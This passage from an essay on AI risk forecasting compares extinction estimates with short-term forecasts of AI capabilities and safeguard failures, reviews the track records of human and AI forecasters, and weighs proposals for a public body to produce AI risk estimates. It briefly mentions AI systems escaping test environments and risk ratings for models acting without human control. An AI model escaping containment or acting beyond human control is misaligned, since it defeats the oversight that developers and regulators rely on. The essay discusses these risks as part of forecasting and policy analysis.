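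### AI estimates on the same conditions

Estimates of extinction do badly on nearly all six conditions, but forecasts about AI over the next year or two do much better.

| Condition | Chance of extinction from AI | Capabilities, incidents and safeguard failures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | None that anyone could score | Many within two years |
| Inspectable method | Rarely, though Joe Carlsmith published his steps | Often, such as a trend in test scores |
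| Independent review | No official reviewer | Occasional, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic |
| Defined decision | None | When a company must add safeguards |
| Who pays for errors | Everyone | Users, victims and sometimes developers |
| Role of a disaster | Only a lesser disaster could teach anything | Escapes from test environments have already caused alarm |

One test of short-term forecasts comes from early 2025, when 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, predicted how AI would stand at the end of that year. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to outdo humans at every task would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

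| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
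| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These worried forecasters didn't exaggerate AI's progress overall. Their largest errors about the technology and its revenue were underestimates, though they overestimated how much the public would care. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Most other forecasters have also underestimated AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in a 2021 contest expected the best AI system to score 12.7 percent on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The organiser, quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), said the actual score was in "the far right tail" of their forecasts. On four AI questions from the 2022 tournament on existential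 risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He finds that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

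The best-known aggressive forecast also predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had reached about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Other forecasts became outdated almost at once. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that by December AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within weeks a new model could complete about half of the tasks that take about 12 hours, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

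Officials would also need to know what a test score means outside the test, where forecasters may have overestimated AI rather than underestimated it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from test scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. The projected length of tasks that AI could complete at an 80 percent success rate was 33 times what OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times what Google observed. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how well AI will do on a test and still overestimate what it can do in an office, and an estimate of catastrophe depends on both.

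Test scores are an unreliable record in any case. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and turned into an audit of the data. The tests and their rules had changed over time, and many of the repeated measurements came from a few sources. Ten successful forecasts on closely related tests are weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than ten independent successes would be.

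#### Incidents and failed safeguards

Few forecasts of dangerous events have had time to resolve. Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Their median forecasts were 60 percent for cyberattacks, 65 percent for acting without human control, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent, but three questions are too few to show much about accuracy.

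The survey also shows why someone independent should judge the outcomes. OpenAI assigned the ratings itself, and it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, partway through the year, so nobody could score that forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel has forecast financial losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Outsiders can check these outcomes more easily than a company's rating of its own product.

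### AI systems as forecasters

A public body could get forecasts far more cheaply from AI than from people. In Metaculus tournaments, ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best AI systems. On a scale where zero means equal skill, the AI team was 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points by the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system that summer.

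The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems also matched superforecasters on another test in July 2026. The human forecasts dated from 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute had to adjust for the difference. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

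Some of the skill may also come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. On many ForecastBench questions, the forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that, after accounting for luck across 527 tests, no forecaster, human or AI, clearly beat the price it received. Most questions about AI safeguards have no market price to start from.

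Officials mostly need to know what a policy would change, and AI systems have been weaker at forecasting that. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying forecasts of cause and effect with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a government's AI policy.

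AI systems also share people's difficulty in forecasting AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One possible cause is a habit of favoring the status quo. Metaculus tells its own AI systems that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sound advice for most questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. But for an unprecedented catastrophe, the same habit produces a low estimate whether or not the risk is low.

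### How far short-term skill carries over

Even a dramatic advance in AI can be weak evidence about extinction. Suppose an official trusts the superforecasters and the AI experts of the 2022 tournament equally. Their median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38 and 3 percent, which average about 1.7 percent. AI then reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. By Bayes' theorem, the official's trust in the experts should rise from 50 to 79 percent, because 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3) = 0.79. Weighted this way, the average estimate of extinction rises to about 2.4 percent.

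That calculation is generous, because it assumes that people who are good at predicting mathematics results are equally good at predicting extinction. The tournament's data don't support this, since short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. The average also could never rise above the experts' 3 percent, however many results favoured them, so the method can't show whether that estimate is itself far too low.

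Extinction also depends on things that AI forecasters predict less well than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews two well-known scenarios and finds that most of the technical predictions held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete. One of the 2026 expert panel's main disagreements was whether governments would react in time to a smaller disaster, and a forecaster's record of predicting test scores is almost no evidence of how well they can predict that.

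Track records on short-term forecasts are still useful for short-term decisions. If a panel has predicted safeguard failures accurately for several years, a regulator has good reason to use its next forecast when deciding how many safeguards to require.

### A public body for AI estimates

Proposals already exist for most parts of a public forecasting body. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight given to forecasters who do well. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the leading AI research conference establish what researchers agree on. Florida's hurricane commission, which votes in public and has access to trade secrets, offers a model for review.

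*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how such a body could produce its numbers. Working separately, experts estimate how each level of AI capability would affect each step of a particular harm, such as a cyberattack. They then discuss and revise their estimates, and the organisers combine the results. When a company later tests a new model, a regulator can look up the model's capability level and calculate the risk.

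This comes close to what Porter says officials need. The estimates would still rest on judgment, but experts would make those judgments before anyone knew which company's product they would affect, and the same calculation would apply to every developer.

Finding the experts would be difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and a field such as biology or cybersecurity, and that consulting them is slow and expensive. One suggestion is to use language models as panellists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that they would be cheap enough to consult often, and that outsiders could repeat the exercise to check it. It also warns that the models can give confident answers with little basis. If a regulator relied on a developer's model to estimate the risk from that developer's products, critics could reasonably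 object to the conflict of interest.

#### The case against

However careful its procedure, a public body would have nothing like Florida's landfall records and insurance claims to check an extinction estimate against. Its approval of a guess would not provide the justification that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* demands. Official approval could even do harm by making the number look better supported than it is, as the summary of the 1975 reactor study did.

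Whoever appointed the panel's members would largely determine its estimate. Suppose half of a twelve-member panel gave the sceptics' final 0.12 percent from the 2023 study and the other half gave the concerned group's 20 percent. The average would be about 10 percent. If a new government replaced three of the sceptics with people from the concerned group, the average would rise to about 15 percent without any new evidence. Discussion is unlikely to close the gap, since eight weeks of it had little effect in 2023.

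Many of the best-informed people have shares or careers at stake. If the body excluded them, it would lose much of the expertise it needs.

#### The case for

Conflicts of interest haven't stopped other review bodies from working. Florida's commission includes both an insurance-industry actuary and the consumer advocate, and the former critics and defenders who reviewed the reactor study agreed on what was wrong with it. But the reactor reviewers had a detailed calculation to examine. Critics and defenders of a p(doom) would have much less to examine, so a body reviewing AI estimates would first have to require forecasters to publish the steps behind their numbers.

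Disagreement is also less of an obstacle if the body doesn't have to produce a single number. Florida's commission accepts models that give different loss estimates, as long as each meets its standards. An AI body could do the same, publishing several estimates along with their methods, their authors' interests and their track records on questions that have since been resolved. A minister could then adopt any measure that is worthwhile under every estimate, such as a cheap testing rule. People who reject the higher estimates would have no reason to complain that the government had relied on them.

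The approach would not work for a measure that is worthwhile only if the higher estimates are right, such as a long halt to AI development. The body could show the public how much the decision depends on which estimate is used, but elected politicians would have to choose the estimate and defend their choice. They could not use the number to avoid responsibility, as the Army Corps did.

The body would be most likely to earn trust if it started with forecasts of incidents and safeguard failures, which people could check within a year or two. But its record would be a weaker guide to its later forecasts than a weather forecaster's, because rain behaved much the same in 1975 as in 1965, whereas AI systems will have changed greatly by the time the body has built up a record.
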